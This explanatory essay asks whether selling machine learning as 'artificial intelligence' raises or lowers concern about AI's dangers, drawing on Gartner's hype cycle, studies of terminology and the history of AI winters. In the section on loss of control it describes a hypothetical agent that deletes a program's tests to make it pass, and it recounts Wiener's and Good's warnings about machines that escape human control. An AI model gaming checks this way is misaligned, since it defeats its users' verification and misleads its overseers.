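# AI hype and AI risk: does selling machine learning as artificial intelligence raise or lower concern about its dangers?

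## What are a hype cycle, machine learning and AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of research that began in the 1950s, and also a label that companies put on a wide range of products. Most of those products use machine learning, a family of methods in which a program improves at a task by fitting itself to data instead of following hand-written rules. AI risk is the possibility that such systems cause harm, from a wrongly refused loan to, in the worst scenarios, human extinction. Critics of the industry argue that calling these products AI inflates expectations, and that people would discuss the dangers more soberly without the hype. Others answer that a capable technology can do harm under any name, and that when a boom collapses the public may dismiss sound warnings along with exaggerated ones.

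Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time for what it can do or will soon do. An unsupported forecast is therefore hype even if it later comes true. Many scholars use the word more broadly. The position paper *Towards mapping and defining critical hype studies* ties hype to funding, legitimacy and power, and rejects the view that it is only exaggeration. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) also counts as hype talk that persuades investors and officials that a technology is desirable and inevitable. The narrower sense leaves out some of that politics, but it lets readers check whether a claim is hype by comparing it with the evidence.

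### Two systems under one name

A telephone company that wants to know which customers are about to leave can build what the trade calls a churn model. It collects past records (how long each customer stayed, how often they called to complain) together with the outcome, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate those who left from those who stayed. In a simple version with invented numbers, the score might be

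z = −2 + 0.8 × (complaints last month) − 0.05 × (months as a customer)

and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability. A customer of six months with four complaints gets z = 0.9, or about a 71% chance of leaving. A customer of three years with no complaints gets about 2%. The company sends the first one a discount. Real churn models use more data and often more elaborate formulas, but the output is still a number beside a name, and the model can do nothing else.

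A large language model is also built with machine learning. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of weights instead of three. They then train it further, rewarding answers that people prefer and solutions that pass automatic checks. To make the model an agent, they connect it to tools. The model receives a goal and writes an action, such as a command to search a folder or run a program. Other software carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The same agent can repair code and sort invoices without anyone listing its tasks in advance.

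The charge of overselling applies differently to the churn model and the agent. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief, Coyne (2026) argues that companies use "AI" as a marketing term because its meaning is so vague, and that the word suggests artificial general intelligence (AGI), a far more ambitious idea. This is a fair complaint about the churn model, which is a formula sold under a label that suggests a mind. An agent does many of the things the label suggests, so exaggeration about agents tends to concern how reliable they are or what they will be able to do next year. Coyne similarly argues that many claims about current products are really claims about future ones. However, most of the failures in the brief involve predictive tools in areas such as hiring, lending and child welfare, and its judgement that machine learning does poorly on tasks that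 need nuance fits those tools better than current agents.

AGI is a hypothetical or future system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some definitions are stricter. Belsunces Gonçalves describes an imagined system that could perform every human intellectual task and possibly go further, and notes that researchers dispute both the concept and its feasibility. He coins the term "deep hype" for promises of this sort. Ordinary hype about a product can be checked when the product ships. Deep hype places the transformation of civilisation at an unspecified later date, so nobody can check it now, and attention and investment continue in the meantime. Forecasts of catastrophe and confident denials of it are equally hard to check today, which is a reason to hold them loosely but does not show that they are false.

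### Gartner's curve

The phrase "hype cycle" comes from Gartner, a consultancy that advises organisations on buying technology. Jackie Fenn, an analyst there, drew the curve in 1995 to warn clients against buying too early. John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, a seventeenth-century allegory of a journey to salvation, inspired her names for its stages. The chart became famous after a colleague applied it to internet commerce in 1999, shortly before the dot-com crash.

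The curve plots expectations against time, in five phases:

- The innovation trigger is a public announcement or demonstration that draws attention, often before there is a usable product.
- At the peak of inflated expectations, publicity outruns results, and some buyers come in mainly because their rivals have.
- In the trough of disillusionment, the technology has failed to meet those expectations, and interest and investment fall away.
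- On the slope of enlightenment, suppliers fix faults and users learn where the technology is worth having.
- On the plateau of productivity, its benefits are plain enough for cautious organisations to adopt it.

Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) presented the charts to clients as a scorecard for telling hype from reality and a guide to when to adopt a technology. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) goes further and calls the chart an objective map.

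The way Gartner builds the chart gives reasons to doubt that description. The chart combines a bell curve for the rise and fall of enthusiasm with an S-curve for a technology's performance, which improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Both curves are older than the chart. Height therefore represents enthusiasm on the left and increasingly reflects performance toward the right. According to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, the firm changed the label of the vertical axis from "visibility" to "expectations" in 2009. Expectations have no obvious unit, whereas one can measure visibility by counting news stories.

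Analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment rather than by formula. They consult market forecasts, supplier briefings, conversations with clients and sometimes Google search trends, and dozens of them may debate a single chart. One analyst described a rule that an entry never moves backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. However, two entries on the firm's AI chart did move back between 2023 and 2024. Such a rule makes the charts poor evidence that technologies follow the curve, since an entry that can only stay put, advance or drop off the chart will seem to follow it whatever happens to the technology.

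Two groups of researchers have compared the model with data. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these, tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas for power stations, they compared Gartner's treatment with counts of news articles and search requests. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model. Three technologies make a small sample, and news and searches measure attention better than they measure belief. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched a broader source, Gartner's own technology databases, for the cycles the model describes. They reported "incongruences" with the firm's reports but did not dismiss the idea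 of hype. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of how technologies age, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

The hype cycle is thus a consultant's picture rather than a measured regularity. Booms and disappointments do occur, and the picture is a convenient way to describe them, but it is not a good basis for predicting whether or when a given technology will fall, or whether it will recover. In January 2026, Coyne put machine learning near the peak and compared it with internet companies in the late 1990s. This was a judgement about the gap between talk and ability. The comparison also shows why the two should be kept separate, since share prices collapsed around 2000 while the internet kept spreading and improving. A deflation is a fall in expectations of a technology, whether or not its abilities have changed,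 so one cannot tell from a deflation alone what the technology can do.

### Promises that shape the technology

An inaccurate chart can still influence investment. Steinert and Leifer noted the strong influence of Gartner's model on large companies' investment decisions, and a Gartner analyst recalled big American banks that set innovation budgets partly by its charts. The sociology of expectations, a branch of the social study of science, examines such effects. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe its method as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. In their case study of transplanting pig organs into human patients, this means asking who says the organs will one day work, to whom, and what effect the claim has in the meantime, rather than trying to work out whether it is true.

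Promises about a technology mainly create allies and obligations. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that such promises turn into requirements, using cases that included the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Someone makes a broad promise, and it attracts funders, engineers and regulators, who translate it into specific targets. The developers must then meet those targets or explain why they have not, and the promise grows, shrinks or disappears with the results.

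In Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017), Brigitte Nerlich argued that ordinary speakers hear an obligation in the word "promise", while sociologists mean a potential, an image of the future that prompts people to act. A technology can therefore carry a promise in the sociologists' sense even if nobody made one in the everyday sense. Her example was an exchange about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The physicist David Keith had described geoengineering as cheap and technically easy, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society, treated this as a promise. Keith was puzzled because he did not think he had made one, and the writer Oliver Morton objected that the word implied a moral lapse if things turned out otherwise. In Keith's book, the passage led straight into the dangers of the technique, but a reader could remember that it was cheap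 and miss the warning.

Expectations help decide which technologies get a serious attempt, but they cannot make the attempt succeed. Brown and Michael stress that many futures announced with enthusiasm never arrived, because the materials did not behave as hoped or the public was unimpressed. Hype may change the dangers of AI as well as people's fears about it, because it may attract funding for the computers and researchers that make systems more capable. Warnings can attract attention and money too. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" partly with this in mind, to describe criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into dangers.

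### Failure, misuse and loss of control

Arguments about AI risk often go wrong because the speakers have different dangers in mind. One danger is failure, where a system does not do what its seller said it would and someone relies on it anyway. Coyne also lists discriminatory and mistaken results in criminal justice, health insurance and the detection of cheating by students. These usually arise because a model fitted to past decisions picks up whatever predicted the outcome, including race, sex, disability or proxies for them. The model cannot distinguish patterns that reflect merit from those that reflect past injustice. Hype increases this danger because buyers who believe the seller's claims rely on the system for more decisions and check its results less.

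Misuse is harm that happens because the system works. A language model that writes fluent, personal letters for a charity can also write them for a fraudster. Even the churn model could be misused if a company used its accurate scores to find its most loyal customers and raise their prices. Exposing false advertising does little against misuse, because the danger grows with the system's real ability. But exaggerated claims of ability also exaggerate this danger.

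In a loss of control, a system acts against the intentions of the people operating it. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Nobody misused the agent, and it was skilled enough to find the shortcut. Many arguments about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, are based on the same pattern in far more capable systems with access to money, laboratories or weapons. The churn model cannot fail this way, because it takes no actions. For agents, the danger depends on what they can do, what they have learned to aim at and how much freedom people give them. Hype can lead people to give agents more freedom, even when it misdescribes what the agents can do.

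These dangers can be hard to tell apart in practice. When an agent wipes a database, investigators may have to work out whether it misunderstood the instruction or understood it and did something else. The dangers also do not divide neatly into present and future. Fraud is a form of misuse, but like biased decisions, it is also a present harm, meaning damage that AI systems already do.

### How much people worry, and how well

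Whether hype raises or lowers concern is really two questions. Does it change how much people worry? And does it change how well their worry matches the evidence? A risk claim is grounded when its strength fits what is known about what systems can do and how people use them. For systems that do not yet exist the evidence is thinner, and a grounded claim about them has to carry its uncertainty openly. That can still leave room for a good deal of concern, as it does with earthquakes. The amount of concern and its grounding can vary separately:

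| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern** | Job applicants object to a screening model after an audit finds that it marks down disabled people | Customers fear that a churn model will escape its owner's control |
| **Low concern** | A company worries little about a churn model that only decides who receives a discount | A company gives an untested agent access to its bank account because the seller calls it safe |

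Hype can produce either of the mistakes in the right-hand column. Describing machines as thinking may make people fear a formula, while claiming that they never err may reassure people about an agent that does. Critics of hype expect that deflating it will relieve the customers of a baseless fear. Their opponents worry that it will also quiet the job applicants, whose complaint was sound, because people stop listening to warnings about AI once the term has become a byword for exaggeration. An opinion poll would show a drop in concern in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the systems as well as the poll answers.

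## Does calling machine learning "artificial intelligence" inflate expectations?

Eric Siegel, a consultant who helps companies deploy machine learning and who used to teach it at Columbia University, wants those companies to stop calling it AI. He set out his case in Harvard Business Review's *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies* (2023). It runs in four steps:

1. The term "AI" makes people think of human-level ability.
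2. Most business projects do something much narrower, such as running a churn model or flagging fraudulent card payments.
3. The name therefore promises more than the project can deliver, and it distracts managers from deciding which part of the business the predictions should improve.
4. Projects without such an aim mostly fail to deliver value.

Siegel spends most of his effort arguing that "AI" has no modest meaning for a seller to fall back on. Calling it "computers that do something smart" is circular, and listing methods such as machine learning leaves open whether the methods add up to intelligence. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures the ability to fool people, who get better at spotting the trick. Defining AI by hard tasks such as chess fails too, because people stop regarding a task as a mark of intelligence once a computer can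 do it. The only definition Siegel finds workable is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which developers could in principle test on a million varied tasks, from answering complicated emails to running a large company. In his view, anyone who sells a model for predicting customer churn as AI is placing it on the same scale as AGI.

Siegel may be right that the term "AI" is vague but wrong about the effect of that vagueness. "Medicine" is also a vague term, yet people who buy aspirin do not expect it to cure cancer. Showing that "AI" leads managers to expect human-level ability would take evidence about managers, not an argument about definitions. The last step of his argument has a similar gap. Siegel does not compare projects sold as AI with similar projects sold as machine learning, and the fault he diagnoses, that nobody decided what the predictions were for, could make a project fail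 whatever it was called.

Siegel also recommends the plainer name because he expects another AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest after unmet promises, and thinks machine learning would come through it better under its own name. There is some precedent for this. Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that research on practical problems such as speech and image processing continued during earlier winters, often without the AI label.

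### From an empty label to a harmless machine

In an earlier essay, "Why A.I. is a big fat lie" (2019), Siegel also concluded that AI will never kill anyone. The thought is that if "AI" is only a brand, there is nothing behind it to fear.

Whether this conclusion is true depends on what "AI" means. If it means AGI, then AI had killed nobody by 2019 because it did not exist, but that is no evidence about what people might build later. Siegel concedes in a 2023 article that nobody knows if or when AGI could be achieved, which is hard to reconcile with "never". If "AI" means the products that companies sell under that name, the conclusion is false. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con*, includes the case of a Tesla employee who died when his car ran off the road after he had engaged its "Full Self-Driving"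 mode. The argument about business projects depends on neither version of the conclusion, so a reader can accept that churn models are oversold without accepting any claim about what more capable systems might do.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made much the same complaint about the label but ended up more worried. Wright (2018) shared his essay "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" with American computing researchers in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. Jordan observed that most of what people called AI was what researchers had long called machine learning. He then described his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots near the heart of the fetus, and a geneticist told the couple that these raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. A test could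 tell them for certain, but it carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done a decade earlier on a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the spots were noise picked up by the newer machine. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter.

That system consisted of a scanner, an old data set and a doctor who trusted the number, and no one would call it intelligent. Jordan reckoned that the same error was reaching many other families. He wanted an engineering discipline for large-scale systems that combine data, software and people, like the one that grew up around bridges and buildings. He thought talk of imitating human minds drew attention away from that work. Jordan and Siegel would both like to hear the word less often, but Siegel expects plainer language to relieve a fear, while Jordan hoped it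 would direct concern to systems that nobody was worrying about.

### A name for a grant proposal

Defenders of the term often reply that it is older than the industry. The mathematician John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop held at Dartmouth College the following year. He had no product to sell, and the field has used the name for its conferences and journals ever since.

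Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accepts the date but argues that the term was marketing even then. In her account, McCarthy and his three co-authors needed a name that would cover problems as varied as programming languages and artificial neurons, appeal to a funder, and distinguish their work from cybernetics, the neighbouring study of control and communication led by Norbert Wiener. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna add that McCarthy had personal reasons for keeping Wiener out.

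Both sides can be right, because a name can attract money and also describe an aim. The Dartmouth proposal did state an aim when it conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, so the term has suggested human-level ability from the start. Today's sellers did not invent that exaggeration, though they may still profit from it. But we cannot infer from a mathematician's motives in 1955 what a hospital manager expects on reading "AI-powered" in a brochure.

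Bender makes the stronger claim that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, match photographs of faces, recommend films and generate text. She argues that the shared name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when the systems are separate and "all purpose-built". She also told GeekWire that calling transcription software "artificial intelligence" makes it sound as if it might be able to do much more.

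She is right about most of that list. A program that predicts protein shapes cannot recommend a film. The general-purpose language models of 2026 are an exception, because nobody built them for one task. Bender distinguishes an algorithm that researchers can train afresh for many tasks from the ambition to build a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. Current models fall between the two, since a single trained system does many jobs but does not match people at all of them. Developers did not need a definition of intelligence to build these models, although Siegel holds that engineers cannot build what they cannot define. They trained the models to predict text, and much of the models' range of abilities came from that training.

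Bender answers that success on tests does not show that a model reasons, because it may be producing likely sequences of words that testers then interpret as reasoning. That is a serious question about how the models work, but a more useful way to judge whether "AI" oversells an agent is to check whether it finishes the tasks its seller says it will, which varies by product. In his article, Siegel asks readers to separate ordinary business projects from the research advances behind products such as ChatGPT. People who extend his complaint to every current system leave out that distinction.

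The term "artificial intelligence" may not cause much of the trouble, either. Bender and Hanna approve of well-tested machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine, and they blame harm on people who oversell automated systems. Yet in some of their examples, people relied too heavily on systems with plainer names. Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 because "machine translation" had turned his "good morning" into "attack them". British students whose exam grades came from a formula in 2020 chanted against "the algorithm".

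### Technical words with everyday meanings

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that the problem extends beyond the label "artificial intelligence" to much of the field's vocabulary. Changing the label would therefore not be enough to solve it. Polysemy is the ordinary capacity of a word to have several related meanings. It becomes strategic when a word conveys a narrow technical meaning to one audience and a richer everyday meaning to another, in a way that benefits the people using it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

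The three authors coin "glosslighting" for the practice of benefiting from a word's everyday meaning while keeping its technical meaning to fall back on. One of their examples is "reasoning". An influential paper showed that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps first. The paper left open whether such a model is "actually" reasoning, but its title includes the claim that the technique "elicits reasoning". Most readers will see only the title, and anyone who objects to it can be referred to the text.

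"Agent" works similarly. In everyday speech, an agent has intentions and can be held responsible. In computing, it can be any program that selects actions in response to inputs. LaCroix and colleagues point out that an "agentic" system is only a language model calling tools in a loop, and they conclude that the novelty lies less in the mechanism than in the name. Their description is accurate, but their conclusion overlooks how much depends on the model. The same loop can be useless with a weak model and can complete long pieces of work with a strong one. Buyers can't judge how much a system can do from a description of how it is built, and a deliberately dull description can lead them to underestimate a capable system by making it sound like an old one.

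This vocabulary can raise or lower concern about AI's dangers. Words such as "agent" make it easier to imagine machines that want things, and the authors argue that glosslighting feeds panic as well as enthusiasm. "Alignment" can reduce concern. To the public it suggests that a system shares human values, but developers usually measure something narrower, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences of the people who rated them. A customer who hears that a model is "aligned" may be more reassured than the measurement justifies.

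The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when he mocked colleagues for giving their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. But neither McDermott nor the 2026 paper measured how readers interpret the words. LaCroix and colleagues say the public is virtually guaranteed to take such terms in their everyday sense. Researchers can test whether that reading changes what people believe about a product.

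### What people hear in the label

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing Siegel's first step. In the first of its two studies, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "computer", with no description of a system. They rated whatever the term brought to mind on several scales, including competence (for example, whether it had great potential and could adapt to new situations) and humanlike qualities, such as having intentions.

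In the second study, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. A system either decides which machine part he should check in a factory or evaluates his performance by analysing recordings of his calls with customers. Within each version, the researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker, using six technical terms and "a manager". The average ratings for some of the terms were as follows, with a dash for combinations the study did not use.

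| Term | Competence (1–5) | Humanlike qualities (1–5) | Trust in evaluating Chris (1–7) | Trust in assigning his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 1.65 | – | – |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 2.09 | – | – |
| Statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Manager | – | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |

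The competence ratings partly support Siegel. People expected more of "artificial intelligence" than of "machine learning" by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, a moderate difference equal to roughly six-tenths of the typical spread in people's ratings. But the old word "computer" scored at least as high as "artificial intelligence", so a high rating does not require a term that alludes to a mind. Participants also judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 specific tasks, including diagnosing illness, predicting the weather and identifying faces. This was the question closest to the claim that "AI" makes people expect human-level ability, and the term made no detectable difference to the answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans may have hidden an effect by leading people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

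The trust ratings suggest that the name "artificial intelligence" does not simply inflate expectations. When the system judged Chris's performance, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than a "statistical model", by more than one point out of seven, and also thought it less fair. In the factory story, they trusted "artificial intelligence" more. The task mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher for assigning maintenance work than for evaluating an employee. A company that calls its staff-rating software AI may therefore impress investors with its potential while making the staff more suspicious of it. The second study did not include "machine learning", so it did not test whether Siegel's preferred name would have earned more trust.

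People's feelings about the names also vary in ways that have little to do with intelligence. In *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon tested how such terms affected anxiety among 552 people, who viewed "computers" more favourably than "robots" or "new technologies". Familiarity may explain part of this, since the participants in Langer's first study also rated computers as by far the most familiar item.

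Neither team can say how the associations arose. Langer's participants had already seen years of films, news and advertising. The experiment shows that the label raised the technology's perceived potential before ChatGPT made it familiar, but it cannot separate the influence of marketing from that of fiction. The effect was probably also larger because participants were given no description of the technology. The researchers expect the name to matter less once people learn, say, that a system made accurate predictions in 95% of cases, which a careful buyer would ask about. They also asked participants for opinions, not for decisions about whether to buy or rely on anything.

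### Verbs that make machines think

A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested the language around the label. In it, 815 people in the United States answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations, two of language models and two of recommendation systems. The researchers edited one packet on each technology to use anthropomorphic language, which attributes human characteristics to machines, and the other to avoid it. For example, one anthropomorphic packet included a lament that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

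The researchers compared how much each group's answers changed on 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, the replacement of doctors and teachers, loss of human control, and AI's overall effect on society. They reported Bayes factors, which express how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the humanlike wording on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the thirteenth, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

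To check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave 97 people a fifth packet of articles, called Doomsday, about catastrophic dangers. These readers came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this was overwhelming (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also had less confidence that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the fear most closely tied to the packet's subject.

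The Doomsday results need some care because Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also changed after the reading, which could explain part of any shift. The question about society stayed the same. The comparison between humanlike and plain wording is more reliable because both groups answered the same questions before and after reading. The results suggest that what a text says about danger can shift opinion within an hour, while replacing "thinks" with "processes" has little effect in that time.

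In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie urge scientists, journalists and everyone else to describe these systems more accurately, even if it feels clumsy at first. But a 2024 experiment that both took part in, cited by Hou and colleagues, found that humanlike descriptions had no overall effect on trust. Accuracy may still be worth having for its own sake, but there is little evidence that it would make the public less worried or less excited about AI.

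None of this rules out an effect from years of marketing. The plain packets still included the phrase "today's AI boom", so the study did not test the label. More importantly, its readers had already lived through more than three years of publicity about chatbots. If that publicity had taught them to think of the models as minds, a few pages of prose, careful or careless, would do little to change their view. The same null result would appear if wording had never mattered. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to follow people over a long period or compare places where the same products arrived under different names. Hou and colleagues also note that an effect too small to detect among 815 people could still matter across a whole country.

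### AI washing

Some sellers engage in AI washing, which means claiming that a product or company uses AI when it does not, or exaggerating how much it does. Langer and colleagues cite a 2019 report in *The Verge* that 40% of Europe's "AI startups" did not use AI, although in many cases outside databases had applied the label, not always at the firms' request. Two US agencies have brought cases over AI washing: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices what they tell consumers.

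From 2019 to 2023, the investment adviser Delphia said it used AI and machine learning on its clients' data to help choose investments. The SEC found that it did not have the capabilities it claimed, and in March 2024 Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Siegel's remedy would not have helped here, because the claim to use machine learning was also false.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and said that it eliminated the need for human order-takers. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The agency told Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it. Such deception can distort concern about AI as well as sales. A customer whose order goes through smoothly credits the machine with a person's work, and may conclude that it is ready to take jobs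 it cannot yet do.

Workado did have a working model, a detector that was supposed to tell whether a person or a machine had written a text. The company advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had built the detector for academic writing, and that independent testing on general text put its accuracy at 53%, little better than chance. The settlement became final that August. It carried no fine, but it barred Workado from making claims about accuracy without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers.

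In each case the agency could check a specific claim about whether the software existed, who took the orders, or how often the detector was right. Most of what Siegel complains about involves no such claim. A company that sells a genuine churn model as "AI" is using the word as the field has used it for decades. If the buyer imagines something cleverer, the company still hasn't made a false statement that a regulator could challenge.

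## Has concern about AI's dangers risen and fallen with the hype?

The history of AI includes two booms that ended in funding cuts and a third that is still going, so it covers decades of publicity whose effect on people's fears an hour-long experiment can't measure. If hype drives concern, worry about AI should have grown in the boom years and faded in the AI winters that followed. This is hard to check because regular polls about AI began only recently. For most of the period, the evidence is what scientists and journalists wrote, and they may have been more worried or less worried than their readers.

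### Promises and warnings in the first boom

AI researchers made bold promises almost from the start. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The chess prediction came true in 1997, almost thirty years late.

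In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whom John McCarthy had wanted to keep out of the Dartmouth workshop, published a warning in the journal *Science* about machines that work too fast for people to interrupt. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he argued that anyone who starts such a machine should be sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want. He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it.

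One of Wiener's examples was a draughts program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that improved with practice until it could beat Samuel. Samuel, who had put "machine learning" in the title of his 1959 paper on the program, thought Wiener's fear was baseless. He replied in *Science* later in 1960 that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. But Wiener's argument required only a slightly wrong instruction and enough speed, not a will, and it applies whether the program is called machine learning or artificial intelligence.

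I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, went further in 1965. In his paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

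Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build this machine before the end of the twentieth century. His forecast was as unsupported as Simon's, and it was wrong. He also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early. His warning, in the same few pages, was about what would follow if such a machine existed, so it did not depend on the date.

Neither paper shows that the public was afraid. Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. *The New York Times* hardly used the term "artificial intelligence" in these years. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz searched the newspaper's abstracts, or article summaries, from 1956 to 1986. They found only 40 that refer to AI, the earliest from 1977, compared with 247 that mention robots. The robots mentioned in the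 1950s were mostly missiles, and those in the next two decades were mostly in space. Americans did worry in the 1960s that automation would take their jobs, but they were mainly thinking of factory machinery.

The best-known piece of popular alarm came late in the boom. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and called it the first electronic person. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The article also attributed to him the remark that people would survive only as long as computers allowed it and, with luck, might be kept as pets. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, and histories of AI by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier record his objection. The quotations are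 therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but better evidence that a popular magazine thought its readers would enjoy an extravagant promise together with a frightening joke.

### The Lighthill report and Weizenbaum's book

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI. Lighthill was an applied mathematician with no stake in the field. His 1973 report divided the research into automation for practical purposes, computer models of the brain, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found some value in the first two and very little in the third. He wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised.

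His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution by trying sequences of steps may work on a toy problem but fail on a real one, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. With ten choices at each step, there are a thousand possible sequences of three steps and ten billion of ten steps. Researchers had shown programs that worked in small, tidy settings and assumed they would scale up.

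The council withdrew most of its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a handful of universities. The American military's research agency also cut back its open-ended funding in the 1970s. Researchers later called this the first AI winter. Lighthill found that the machines did not work well enough, and he said almost nothing about danger. If the general-purpose robot was a mirage, as he argued in a televised debate in 1973, there was no point in asking how to control one.

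Fear of superhuman machines did become less prominent for a while, as one would expect if it followed the hype. But one of the most influential attacks on AI, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, appeared in 1976, in the middle of the slump. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it ten years after writing ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements back into questions without understanding them. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but she still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients.

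Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging in court or counselling the distressed, even if computers could perform them. He also worried that institutions were coming to rely on large programs that nobody fully understood. These concerns did not depend on AI succeeding. ELIZA alarmed him because people trusted such a simple program, and that kind of fear can persist even when the industry fails to deliver what it promised.

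### Expert systems and the second winter

AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules to a narrow job. People wrote the rules, so these systems were AI without machine learning. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one to check that customers' orders included all the parts they needed, and reported saving millions of dollars a year. Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes.

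In 1984 some of the field's leaders warned of what would come next. At the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott, who had earlier mocked his colleagues for giving programs grand names, chaired a panel on the "dark ages" of AI. He described a worst case in which the military's driverless vehicles did not run, the Japanese project failed, start-ups collapsed, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this condition the AI winter. The panel feared for the field's funding because the public expected too much of AI.

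Much of it came true. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, when cheaper machines could do the same work. Military funders cut their budgets, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without achieving its more ambitious aims.

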